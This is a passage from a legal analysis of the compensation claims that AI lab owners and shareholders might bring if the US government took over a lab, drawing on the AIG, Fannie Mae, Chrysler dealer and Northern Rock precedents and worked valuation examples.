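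The government then let its November 3 deadline pass without filing anything (Poist, 2025, *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win*). The case went back to the Claims Court, and in 2026 the two sides were negotiating a settlement. A lawyer for the landlords told Multifamily Dive that he expected the government to pay about $1 billion to roughly 1,800 of them. That is far less than the $50 billion Dyk had feared, presumably because most landlords never sued. The ruling binds the Claims Court for now, but the government could ask the Supreme Court to reject it in a later case, including one about an AI lab.

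### How a lab's owners would fare under *Darby*

Suppose the president ordered a department to take over a lab under the Defense Production Act, and a court later held that the act did not authorize the takeover. The owners would argue that the department normally administers the act and had tried in good faith to apply it. That argument is reasonable, but the landlords had additional facts in their favor. Congress had extended the moratorium and provided more than $46 billion in rental assistance, ultimately meant for landlords. Prost cited both as signs that the government should pay. She also cited President Trump's instruction to the CDC to consider halting evictions, though Dyk objected that a president cannot substitute for Congress.

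The *Darby* test could work against owners when officials behaved badly. At the AIG trial, emails in which government lawyers doubted their own legal position helped Starr prove an illegal exaction. In a takings case, the government could cite similar emails as evidence that officials had not acted in good faith, and so had not carried out a taking. A lab's owners could use the 1945 law, which Wheeler read as barring unauthorized controlling stakes, to help prove that a seizure was illegal. But the government could argue that the law explicitly prohibited the seizure, which would defeat a takings claim.

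Prost recognized that some owners would go uncompensated, but she thought this was necessary to protect Congress's control over spending when officials clearly act against its wishes. She also expected courts to identify such cases quickly and end the occupation.

### Why tariffs are easier to return than shares

An owner without a takings claim would have to rely on an exaction claim. In 2026 the government began refunding a very large sum in tariffs that it had collected without authority. President Trump had imposed the tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency. In February the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that this power does not include imposing tariffs. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the ruling invalidated the "reciprocal" tariffs and others on goods from countries such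 as Canada, China and Mexico.

The justices left refunds to the Court of International Trade, which hears customs cases. Justice Kavanaugh warned in dissent that the process was likely to be a "mess", according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The tariff refunds have been slow, but most of the money has gone back. The government had refunded about $100 billion by early August, according to KABC's *$100B Returned to Importers Following Tariff Court Ruling* (2026). Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds*, put the total at stake at $166 billion. ABC News' *Government fights trade judge’s order for tariff refunds to all importers* (2026) reported that government lawyers were contesting the judge's order because it covered companies that had not sued. The customs agency delayed part of its refund system to make sure it would not disturb other duties, according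 to Law360's *Next Phase Of IEEPA Refund System 'Temporarily Delayed'*. In November, lawyers for a class of importers asked the court to make the refunds automatic.

These disputes are mostly about who gets a refund and how soon. The amount is simple, because an importer that paid $1 million in illegal tariffs is owed $1 million. The refund is based on what the importer paid, even though some importers probably recovered part of the cost by raising prices. CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs struck down* reported that some of the refunded money was going to consumers.

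An AI lab would have a better chance of recovering an illegal fee or share of its profits than the value of shares it was forced to issue. If officials illegally charged a lab $1 billion in cash for permission to release a model, a court could order them to pay it back. If they demanded new shares instead, the court would have to choose a date on which to value them, and the price on that date might reflect government contracts or loans. The government might also have sold the shares, and a court that measured the loss as Wheeler did might award nothing.

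### Stopping a seizure before it needs a price

Owners who get their company back quickly can avoid the problem of valuing it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and a district court blocked the seizure. In June the Supreme Court affirmed the district court's ruling in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because Congress had not given the president the power to seize the mills. The Court never had to decide what the government owed for the mills.

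Judges often refuse to block an action if the injured party could collect damages afterwards. The Court did not make the steel companies wait, because earlier cases, including *Hooe*, cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful seizure, and because the damages would be "difficult, if not incapable, of measurement".

*Darby* has weakened the first reason. If the government seized a lab on doubtful authority, its lawyers could now tell a district judge that the owners did not need an order because they could sue for compensation later. The owners would have to rely more on the second reason, which is probably stronger for a lab than for a steel mill. A judge who returned a lab's offices could not easily undo the government's access to its secret model weights and training methods. So the owners would need an order within days, while the steel companies waited two months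 for a final ruling.

### What remains of Wheeler's either-or rule

Under *Darby*, a lack of authority no longer automatically rules out a taking, as Wheeler had assumed it did. It still does when officials' actions had no plausible connection to their duties, violated an explicit prohibition or skipped a step that Congress required. Owners in those cases could seek money only through an exaction claim.

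In *Darby*, the Federal Circuit did not decide whether one seizure can support both a takings claim and an illegal exaction claim. The landlords had alleged both, but they told the judges that there was no need to rule on the exaction claim if the takings claim survived. A takings claim can now sometimes survive even if the seizure was illegal, but owners cannot establish a taking by showing that the seizure was illegal. The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shareholders in *Washington Federal* lost their takings claim partly because they had based it on the illegality of the takeover.

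A lab's owners should therefore still plead both a taking and an exaction. For the takings claim, they would not need a statute that requires repayment. For the exaction claim, they could cite Wheeler's ruling on consent if the lab's board had agreed to the takeover under pressure.

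## Four ways to take over an AI lab and the claims each would leave

The AIG, Fannie Mae and car dealer cases depended on whether officials had legal authority and on four other questions that mattered as much. The courts answered those four differently in each case.

| Question | AIG | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Chrysler dealers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the government have legal authority? | No, according to the trial judge; the appeals court did not decide | Yes, under the 2008 law | The dealers did not base their claim on a lack of it |
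| Whose property was at stake? | AIG's | The companies' in the takings suits; the shareholders' own rights in the contract suit | The dealers' own franchise agreements |
| Could the owner keep the government out? | Not decided | No, because the law allowed a conservatorship | Did not come up, because the government never acquired the franchises |
| Was there a loss? | No, according to the trial judge; the appeals court did not decide | Yes, according to the jury in the contract suit | None that the dealers could prove |
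| Was there a contract? | Yes, but between AIG and the New York Fed | Yes, the terms of the shares | Yes, but with Chrysler, which rejected it in bankruptcy |

None of these plaintiffs recovered anything under the Constitution. The shareholders lost largely because courts thought the companies had suffered the harm. Each dealer had a claim of its own, based on its agreement with Chrysler, but the dealers could not prove that the agreements would have been worth anything without the rescue. AI lab investors who wanted the government to pay them directly would need both a claim of their own and a loss they could prove.

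The rulings differ most on consent. Judge Wheeler ruled that AIG's consent was no defense to an illegal exaction, though the appeals court later vacated his ruling. In its 2022 *Fairholme* decision, the Federal Circuit counted the consent of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's boards against the takings claim. The judge at the dealers' trial found that Chrysler had freely chosen to drop the dealers, so the government had not taken anything from them.

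These positions are compatible. An exaction claim depends on what the law lets officials do, and a company's agreement does not change that. A taking usually means the government acquired something without the owner's agreement. If a lab's board gave in to pressure, its consent would probably weaken a takings claim more than an exaction claim.

### How the labs differ from the companies rescued in 2008

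Anthropic is a Delaware company. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

OpenAI is also a Delaware company and does not appear to have listed its shares yet, though in June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that it would probably publish its own filing before Anthropic set a share price. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a publicly traded Delaware company. xAI is part of SpaceX, a Texas company that went public in June, so a court would probably apply Texas law to decide whether SpaceX's shareholders had claims of their own.

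None of these labs has a federal charter like Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's, and no law let a regulator put an AI lab into conservatorship when most of the labs' investors bought in. This matters because the courts in the failed-bank cases relied on the fact that the owners had gone into business under laws that allowed a seizure.

At least one lab is also in much better financial health than AIG, which was about to run out of cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand before its public offering. The company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

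Control of Anthropic is unusually separate from its financial value. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before the offering, describes several classes of stock:

- Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each.
- Class N shares, which mainly belong to business partners, have the same financial rights as Class A but normally no votes.
- Class T shares belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors.
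- A single Class F share belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors.

Employees also have a class of stock that votes on a few matters. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The special shares held by the trust, founders and employees pay no dividends or anything else. Someone with no financial stake in Anthropic could therefore control it, even if someone else owned most of its financial value.

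No court has ruled on a seizure of an AI lab, so the answers in this table and the discussion that follows are inferences from the earlier cases. They assume that the lab is solvent and that the government pays less than a fair price.

| Question | Lab issues new shares | Statute transfers existing shares | Conservatorship and profit sweep | Government takes weights and data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
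| Legal authority? | Doubtful without a new law | Yes | Yes | Depends on the law officials use |
| Whose property? | The lab's | The shareholders' | The lab's, but shareholders also have contract rights | The lab's, and that of any company whose data centers it rents |
| Could the owner keep the government out? | Probably | Probably | Uncertain | Probably |
| A loss? | Yes | Yes, though perhaps a small one for shares with only voting rights | Yes | Yes |
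| A contract? | The share deal, which the government would cite as consent | Not needed | Yes, the terms of the shares | Mainly the lab's contracts with suppliers and customers |

### Making the lab issue new shares

Suppose officials told a lab that it would lose all government business unless it issued new stock that gave the government 79.9 percent of its shares for almost no money. Of the four takeovers, this is the closest to what happened at AIG. Under the appeals court's ruling in the AIG case, the claim would belong to the lab.

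The lab could argue, as Starr did, that a power to deal with a company or direct its work does not include a power to own it. If that failed, the lab would bring a takings claim. Its argument based on the right to exclude should be strong, since an ordinary company can refuse to sell its shares to any buyer.

New shares alone would not give the government control of Anthropic. The founders' share carries 50.1 percent of the votes no matter how many other shares exist, so the government could get at most 49.9 percent this way, and the trust would still choose most of the directors. Officials would also have to get the company's charter changed, and Delaware law generally gives a class of stock its own vote on a change that would harm its special rights.

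If officials got around that vote, the founders' company might have a direct claim, because it would have lost a right that nobody else held. Prost doubted that AIG's common shareholders were united enough to have blocked the deal, but a single owner of a whole class of shares would not need anyone else in the class to agree.

The government's best answer would be that the lab's board agreed. The most detailed findings on this kind of argument come from the Chrysler dealers' trial. In her 2019 opinion, reprinted in the appendix to *Taylor & Sons, Inc. v. United States* (Taranto and Firestone, 2021), Judge Nancy Firestone required the dealers to show that the government had either expressly directed Chrysler to accept its plan or taken away Chrysler's other options.

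They could not show either. Chrysler had asked for help, and every witness with direct knowledge testified that the government never forced it to do anything. Chrysler had also proposed cutting its dealers from 3,298 to 2,005 over four years, as the Justice Department noted in its brief. Firestone found that Chrysler had accepted the government's plan in its own "best business judgment".

A lab might have better evidence of coercion. The Pentagon openly threatened Anthropic before designating it a supply chain risk. In the dealers' 2014 appeal, the court said it could also matter whether the government had helped create the economic circumstances behind the alleged coercion. Firestone found that Chrysler's troubles went back years and that the government hadn't caused them. If officials blacklisted a lab and then offered to lift the blacklist in return for shares, they would have created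 the pressure themselves.

However, a lab's financial strength could hurt it here. Firestone thought Chrysler was free to refuse the plan even though the alternative was liquidation. A lab with more than $100 billion in cash could refuse an offer far more easily, so a court might be quicker to call its consent voluntary. But the cash would also help the lab prove its loss, because nobody could say the lab would have failed without the government.

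Her test also comes from a case in which dealers complained about pressure on Chrysler, whereas a lab would be complaining about pressure on itself. The Federal Circuit did not review her findings on coercion.

Starr also argued that the government's pressure violated the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, but the appeals court never resolved this argument. The doctrine bars the government from coercing people into giving up constitutional rights by threatening to withhold a benefit, even one it is free to refuse. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), in which a water agency would not give a landowner a building permit unless he accepted a smaller project or paid for work on public land elsewhere.

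Wheeler dismissed Starr's claim under this doctrine before trial. Prost did not decide whether it could apply, because the shareholders had no claim of their own. A lab could argue that officials had made government contracts conditional on the lab giving up its right to compensation for its shares. The government would answer that *Koontz* concerned a land-use permit, and that a customer may choose whom it buys from. The lab's case would be stronger if officials threatened more than the loss of government business, such as a ban on selling its models to anyone.

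### Transferring existing shares by law

Congress could instead pass a law transferring the lab's existing shares to the government. Such a law would normally give the government authority for the transfer, so the owners would claim a taking rather than an illegal exaction.

If the government took the lab's existing shares, the shareholders would be in a much better position than Starr was. When Prost refused to treat AIG's issue of new shares as a seizure of old ones, she explained that a transfer of existing shares, unlike an issue of new ones, directly links the person who loses them with the person who gets them. The day after such a transfer, the lab would have the same money, employees and models, but its former shareholders would have lost their property. A payment to the lab would go to the government, its new owner. The claim should therefore belong to the shareholders under both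 parts of Delaware's *Tooley* test. *Fairholme* weakened Prost's remark as a precedent but did not involve a transfer of existing stock.

A takings claim would probably belong to whoever held the shares when the transfer took effect. The Claims Court dismissed one fund's takings claim partly because the fund had not owned its shares when the net worth sweep began, although the Federal Circuit did not review that reason. In the $812 million case, by contrast, contract claims passed to later buyers of the shares. An investor who sold on rumors of a seizure could have no claim under either rule.

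Google DeepMind would be a simpler case because it has a corporate parent. If the government took DeepMind's shares, the claim for compensation would belong to Alphabet, and Alphabet's board would decide whether to sue. Alphabet's investors would not have direct claims because they would still hold their Alphabet shares.

How such a law would work at Anthropic depends on which shares it covered. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, begins with the simple case of a company with 100 million shares trading at $2 each. The government could take them all for $200 million, though the shareholders might argue that buyers normally pay more than the market price for a whole company. Porcaro's larger point is that the government might be able to seize control of Anthropic for much less than its market value.

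Anthropic's share structure makes this plausible. A law could transfer only the trust's Class T shares and the founders' Class F share to the government, which would then choose all the directors without taking any shares from the public.

The trust and the founders' company would have direct claims, but perhaps not large ones. Compensation depends on the owner's loss, and neither kind of share pays its owner anything. The trustees could not profit from their votes. The founders could argue more plausibly that their control has a price, because buyers regularly pay extra for control.

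Public investors could be worse off than if the government had taken their shares. They would keep their stock and their right to any dividends, but the directors would answer to the government. If the share price fell, the investors' most obvious complaint would be that the directors were running Anthropic badly or for the government's benefit, and courts would often treat the loss as the company's rather than theirs.

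Shareholders could also sue the government for breaching its duties as a controlling shareholder, but Starr, an AIG shareholder, lost that argument against the New York Fed. A seizure that didn't touch their shares might therefore leave them without a good claim.

### A conservatorship and a profit sweep

In the third kind of takeover, Congress passes a law letting an agency run AI labs as a conservator. The agency then takes control of a lab and agrees to send nearly all of the lab's profits to the Treasury. The government would have clear authority to do this if the law resembled the one for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

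Buying shares in the lab before the law passed would not be enough for a shareholder to do better than Fannie Mae's shareholders did. Some of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's shareholders had also bought before the 2008 law, but the Federal Circuit did not ask when each had invested. It held that the companies lost their right to keep the government out "as of at least 2008".

The date an investor bought stock may matter even less because the claim would belong to the lab. A court would give more weight to what the lab could expect when it built its business than to what an investor expected when buying stock. If the lab won, it would receive the money, and investors who bought after the law passed would benefit along with the others.

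The labs have a better argument from their history than from the purchase date. Courts usually judge a regulatory taking by its economic effect, how far it upsets investors' expectations, and the character of the government's action. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had always been federally chartered companies under close supervision. An AI lab would be more like the coal company in *Pewee Coal*, which won its takings case.

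The lab's position would also be stronger if its board refused to consent. The Federal Circuit relied mainly on the 2008 law and treated the boards' consent as extra support, so a refusal would remove one of the government's arguments but would not be enough to distinguish the case.

These advantages could shrink if Congress regulated the labs in stages. Clevenger thought companies in a regulated industry should expect the rules to change. If Congress first made labs report to an agency, then required licenses, and later allowed conservatorships, the government could argue the last step was foreseeable. Public talk of nationalization is weaker evidence of what investors should have expected, because nobody can know which proposals will become law.

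Early investors in a lab would probably have a better takings case than Fannie Mae's shareholders, but not a strong one. The Claims Court would have to follow *Fairholme* unless it accepted that the rule covers only companies with a history of close federal regulation. The Federal Circuit has not said whether the rule is that narrow.

The contract claim looks more promising, and the lab's lack of a federal charter helps here too. Ginsburg treated the 2008 law as part of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's contracts with their shareholders because both companies had federal charters. Investors in a Delaware lab have a contract based on its charter, its bylaws and Delaware law. A later federal conservatorship law might override some of those terms, but it would less clearly become part of the contract. Congress could try to expressly bar contract claims.

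Anthropic's investors would face an additional problem because the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance their financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its public purpose. Anthropic describes that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A conservator could argue that investors who bought shares on these terms could not expect profit to come first.

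The argument would not justify every sweep, because investors who agree that directors may sometimes put profits second have not agreed that the Treasury may take all the profits. But a jury deciding what investors could reasonably expect would probably hear about the company's purpose, just as the Fannie Mae jury heard about the FHFA's powers.

A public share price would make the loss easier to measure. The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shareholders based their damages on how far the price fell on the day of the announcement. If Anthropic's shares fell 10 percent from their opening value, the same calculation would start at $150 billion. It would be harder for OpenAI's investors while its shares had no daily market price. In either case, investors would probably have to sue the conservator and the lab, and the lab would pay.

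Investors should also be wary of reassuring language in such a law. The 2008 act told the Treasury secretary to consider the need to keep Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac privately owned before buying their stock. The Claims Court held that this created no duty to shareholders, and the Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal of their claims. Investors would need the law to give them a right they could enforce.

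### Taking the weights and data centers

If the government wanted only a lab's technology, it could copy the model weights, occupy the data centers and hire the researchers. The company would be left with its cash, its debts and little remaining business. Shareholders would keep all their shares, but the shares would lose much of their value.

If the seizure was a taking, the company would have a strong claim, because the reasoning in the failed-bank cases would be hard to apply here. If officials lacked authority, courts would use the *Darby* test to decide whether the company could still bring a takings claim.

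The weights are more complicated than the buildings because the government can copy them without removing the originals. If officials secretly used a copy for military purposes, the lab might still sell its models and would have lost less. If they also made the lab delete its own copy or shared the weights with competitors, the damage could be far greater. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* supports treating the forced disclosure of a secret as a taking, but a court would have to decide how much value the secret had lost.

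Many of the data centers an AI lab uses may belong to someone else. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, which suggests that the company relies heavily on outside suppliers. If the government seized a supplier's data center, the supplier would have the clearest claim to compensation.

The lab might not recover much for losing its place in a seized data center. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steelmaker's output, so a customer could not get the steel it had contracted to buy at a good price. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the customer's contract but had not taken it. A lab could try to distinguish *Omnia* by showing that officials seized the data center specifically to get the computing power the lab was using.

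Shareholders would again depend on the company to sue. Its directors would have more reason to do so than AIG's had, because a lawsuit might be the company's most valuable remaining asset and they would have less of a business to protect from the government's displeasure. But any award would go to the company, which would have to pay its creditors, perhaps including its computing suppliers, before shareholders could count on anything.

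Anthropic's public shareholders would have little say in whether the company sued or settled. The trust elects most of the directors, whose duties are not limited to making money. The directors might conclude that a lawsuit would endanger the safe handling of the weights, or accept a small settlement in return for influence over how the government used the weights. A Delaware court would probably respect that choice if independent directors made it carefully and in good faith.

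If the company could not sue, its shareholders might have an argument that Starr never made. Prost noted that the Supreme Court sometimes lets people assert someone else's rights if they have a close relationship with that person and something hinders that person from protecting those rights. AIG was free to sue and chose not to. A lab's investors could argue that their company was not free to sue if officials had threatened its directors or hidden the facts of the seizure from them.

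The argument would probably fail. Prost also pointed out that the Supreme Court had not relaxed its rule in cases about whether a claim belonged to a company or its shareholders. Investors would do better to bring a derivative claim well before its six-year limit ran out.

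## Would the lab have failed without the government?

Whether the lab or its investors brought the claim, they would have to prove a loss. The government would probably respond that the lab would have failed anyway, the same argument that left AIG's shareholders with nothing.

The owners' loss is the but-for value of their shares minus the value of whatever they still have after the takeover.

### A $500 billion example

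Suppose a lab issues new shares that give the government 79.9 percent of the company for almost nothing. The lab is worth $500 billion after the takeover, so the old shareholders' 20.1 percent is worth $100.5 billion. Without the government, the lab would either have survived and been worth the same $500 billion, or failed and left its shareholders with nothing.

| Chance that the lab would have survived on its own | But-for value of the old shareholders' stake | Their loss |
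|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $500 billion | $399.5 billion |
| 50 percent | $250 billion | $149.5 billion |
| 20.1 percent | $100.5 billion | None |
| 0 percent | $0 | None (they gain $100.5 billion) |

The loss disappears at 20.1 percent because a 20.1 percent chance of owning the whole company is worth as much as owning 20.1 percent of it for certain.

At the AIG trial, Wheeler in effect used the last row, which treats failure as certain. That was reasonable for AIG, which needed cash within days and could not find a private lender. It would rarely be so clear whether a lab would have failed without the government.

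A court unsure whether the lab would have survived without the government could decide the question as judges usually decide disputed facts, by asking what is more likely than not. A 51 percent chance of survival would then produce an award of $399.5 billion, and a 49 percent chance would produce nothing. The court could instead weight the award by the chance of survival, as the table does. That comes closer to market value, since a buyer would pay something for a company that might survive. Takings cases normally use market value, so owners would have a good argument for weighting.

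The example also makes two assumptions that a trial would test. The first is that a failed lab would have left its shareholders nothing. But a competitor might pay a lot for its models and research staff. If $150 billion had remained for shareholders after the lab paid its debts, they would have lost $49.5 billion even if failure was certain.

The other assumption is that the lab keeps its value under the government. Porcaro warns that engineers could flee after a seizure. If the lab's value fell to $250 billion, the old shareholders would keep only about $50 billion. They would then have a loss if the lab had had more than about a 10 percent chance of surviving on its own.

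### Are OpenAI and Anthropic sound?

OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching $10 billion (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). Its operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). This adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay (金融界, 2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*). OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 in the second quarter. The Wall Street Journal judged that the company "remains far off from profitability" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

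Anthropic is in better shape. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, although the two companies have historically counted revenue differently. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) shows a loss of $80 billion for the first half of the year, but most of that came from a change in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares, which cost the company no cash. Excluding that and some other items, including stock pay, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.62 billion. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its public offering.

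Neither company resembles AIG, whose cash shortage became critical over a single weekend. OpenAI's losses are large, but its investors can foresee them and have chosen to fund them. The company shared its third-quarter results with investors on November 10, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had already collected the first $11 billion, about equal to one quarter's adjusted operating loss, though an operating loss is not the same as cash spent.

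Investors who pay that price have presumably allowed for the chance that OpenAI will fail. If a court reduced a market price set before the takeover to account for the risk of failure, it would count that risk twice. The $500 billion in the example is different because it is the lab's value after the takeover, when government backing may have removed much of the risk.

The government could still dispute OpenAI's valuation. A price from a private funding round depends on a few investors, who often get better terms than existing shareholders have. Landymore also notes that OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. If those investors lost confidence, OpenAI might have to cut its spending quickly. That would reduce the value of its shares, but it would be far from enough to prove that they would have been worthless.

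Anthropic's weak point is what it has promised to pay for computing power. Tully counts $630 billion in seven contracts, and Mowshowitz's estimate of all its commitments was higher. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 percent of Tully's total, so it owes roughly $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. That is more than twice its cash after the offering. If its sales stopped growing, it might eventually be unable to pay. But a court would have to value the company on the day of the takeover, and the payments are presumably spread over years.

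On these figures, Anthropic belongs near the first row of the table. OpenAI is harder to place, but its chance is probably well above 20 percent, the level at which the loss disappears.

This could change quickly after a disaster. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If a lab's model caused such an incident, claims for damages could make the lab insolvent. The government would also be most likely to take over a lab then, and the reasoning that defeated AIG's shareholders would fit much better.

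### Did the lab depend on the government?

The government might argue that much of a healthy lab's value came from federal contracts or other support. The best evidence against this is that Anthropic's revenue grew after the government began dropping its technology. In February, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using it. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to about $17 billion in the third.

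Anthropic's prospectus warned that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Government lawyers could quote this warning, but it concerns harm the government might cause and is not an admission that the company needs government help.

If federal business does add to a lab's value, *United States v. Fuller* (1973) is a useful precedent for the government. In that case, the government took land from a ranching company that also grazed cattle on nearby federal land, under permits the government could revoke. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the government did not have to pay for the value those permits added to the ranch. By the same reasoning, it might not have to pay for the part of a lab's value that came from federal contracts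 it was free to end.

Even so, the effect might be small. If such contracts accounted for $25 billion of the lab's $500 billion value, the old shareholders' loss would fall from $399.5 billion to $374.5 billion. To reduce the loss further, the government would need to show that the rest of the business could not have survived without it.

An emergency loan would be riskier for the owners. If the government took shares in a lab in return for a loan that kept it from failing, the government's lawyers could cite *A & D Auto Sales* to argue that a court should consider what would have happened to the lab without the loan. Owners planning for a possible takeover would therefore be wise to keep the lab from needing federal money.

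### Would a safety order have stopped it anyway?

The government might argue that it could lawfully have stopped the lab from operating, an argument with no close parallel in the 2008 cases. If officials believed the lab's models were too dangerous to release, they might say that a safety order would have destroyed the shares' value without a takeover.

*Fuller* also gives this argument some support. The Court described a general principle that the government need not pay for value it could have destroyed by using another lawful power. But it added that the principle has limits, and it would be surprising if officials could avoid paying for a company merely by pointing to an order they never issued. Because the but-for test depends on what would have happened, not on everything the government might have done, a court should look for evidence that officials were going to issue the order, such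 as a draft and a law that authorized it.

A lab can also keep operating under government restrictions. In June 2026, the government imposed an export control on Anthropic's models, and Fortune reported that the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 47 percent in the following quarter. In the example, if an order would have cut the lab's value by 30 percent, the old shareholders' but-for value would be $350 billion and their loss would be $249.5 billion. The order would have to destroy about 80 percent of the lab's value to eliminate their loss.

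Another problem with the argument is that the order might have applied to the lab under government ownership too. Suppose it would have reduced the lab's value to $100 billion whoever owned it. The old shareholders would have had $100 billion without the takeover and $20.1 billion after it, a loss of $79.9 billion. To reduce that loss to zero, the government would have to show that it would have closed the lab under private owners but let it keep operating under public control.

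The lab might have failed without the government, and officials might sincerely believe that only the government could keep a dangerous model secure. But the owners would reply that the government had threatened to close a valuable business so that it could acquire it cheaply, and the judge would have to decide which account was true. The owners would have to prove what the lab would have been worth without the government's intervention, probably without access to classified evidence about the danger.

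### Had the price already fallen?

The government could also point to a fall in the share price before the takeover. Anthropic's first week on the stock market shows how much the date could matter:

- On November 19, the shares, which Anthropic had sold at $83, rose as high as $114.99. CBS News put the company's value at that price above $2 trillion.
- On November 20, they fell 8.5 percent in a wider sell-off of AI stocks, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*.
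- On November 24, they dropped below $83 for the first time, as Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, reported. They touched $75.61 and closed at $81.91, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*.

The low was 34 percent below the high, a difference of nearly $700 billion in the company's total value within four trading days. Investors' projected valuation had already fallen from $2 trillion in August to between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion by late October, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026).

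Courts normally value property as of the date the government takes it, so shareholders would bear the loss from an ordinary market fall before that date. A takeover on November 24 would therefore have cost the government less than one on November 19. But the fall would not show that the company was failing. If the shares had lost a third of their value, the government would still owe compensation for whatever it took of the remaining two thirds.

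The result should be different if the government's own threats had caused the fall. *United States v. Miller* (1943) concerned land in California that the government needed for a federal water project. Congress authorized the project in August 1937, and the government sued to acquire the land in December 1938. The trial judge refused to let the owners count any increase in value that the project had caused after the authorization. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed, because the land had probably been within the project's scope from the start.

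*Miller* concerned a rise in value, but the same logic applies to a fall. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that changes in value caused by a project should neither increase nor reduce what the owner receives. That remark was not essential to the ruling, because the main dispute was whether a judge or a jury should decide if land fell within a project's original scope. Congress wrote a similar rule into a 1970 law on federal land purchases, but that law covers only real property, not shares.

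Suppose takeover threats had reduced the lab's value from $500 billion to $300 billion, and the value stayed there after the government acquired 79.9 percent of the lab. The old shareholders would keep shares worth about $60 billion. A court would measure their loss as about $240 billion if it started from the $300 billion value, or about $440 billion if it disregarded the effect of the threats and started from $500 billion.

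The same principle should apply if government threats made a lab run out of money. Investors might abandon a funding round because they feared the government was about to take the company. Officials could then say the lab would have failed without them, but only because they had scared away the investors who were paying for its losses.

This would be hard to prove, because shareholders would have to separate the effect of the threats from everything else that moved the price, and on November 20 Anthropic's shares fell along with other AI stocks. The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac investors had a simpler task because they could link a single announcement, the net worth sweep, to one day's fall in the share price.

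Shareholders would also need to show when the takeover project began. In *Miller*, the government had committed itself by the date of the authorization. An order to prepare the takeover of a named lab might mark the start, but a president's vague remarks about taking stakes in AI companies probably would not. The share price would reflect some political risk even before any project existed. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune in June that anyone betting on these companies should have seen government intervention coming.

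The owners and the government could also disagree about pressure that officials had applied for other reasons. If the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic had lowered the company's value and a takeover had followed a year later, the owners would want to treat the two as parts of one campaign. The government would say the designation was a separate decision about whom to buy from.

None of this helps shareholders if officials make threats but never acquire anything. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Danforth v. United States* (1939) that changes in a property's value caused by a planned project are a normal part of owning it and not a taking.

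### Could Congress order courts to assume failure?

In Britain, Northern Rock's shareholders could not argue about what would have happened without government help, because Parliament had already decided the question. Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets. When those markets froze in 2007, the Bank of England gave it emergency support, and customers lined up outside its branches to withdraw their savings. The government nationalized it in February 2008 under a law Parliament had passed that week.

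An independent valuer had to decide what Northern Rock's shareholders should receive. The law required the valuer to assume that the Bank of England and the Treasury had withdrawn all their financial help and would give no more. The compensation order also required the valuer to assume that Northern Rock could not continue as a going concern and was already in administration, a British insolvency procedure.

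The valuer concluded that Northern Rock's shares were worth nothing. Shareholders complained that the bank had still owned more than it owed, and that the assumptions used in the valuation had made that result inevitable. English courts rejected their challenge in 2009, and the European Court of Human Rights refused to take up their complaint in 2012. The European court accepted that the government did not have to give shareholders value that only public support had preserved.

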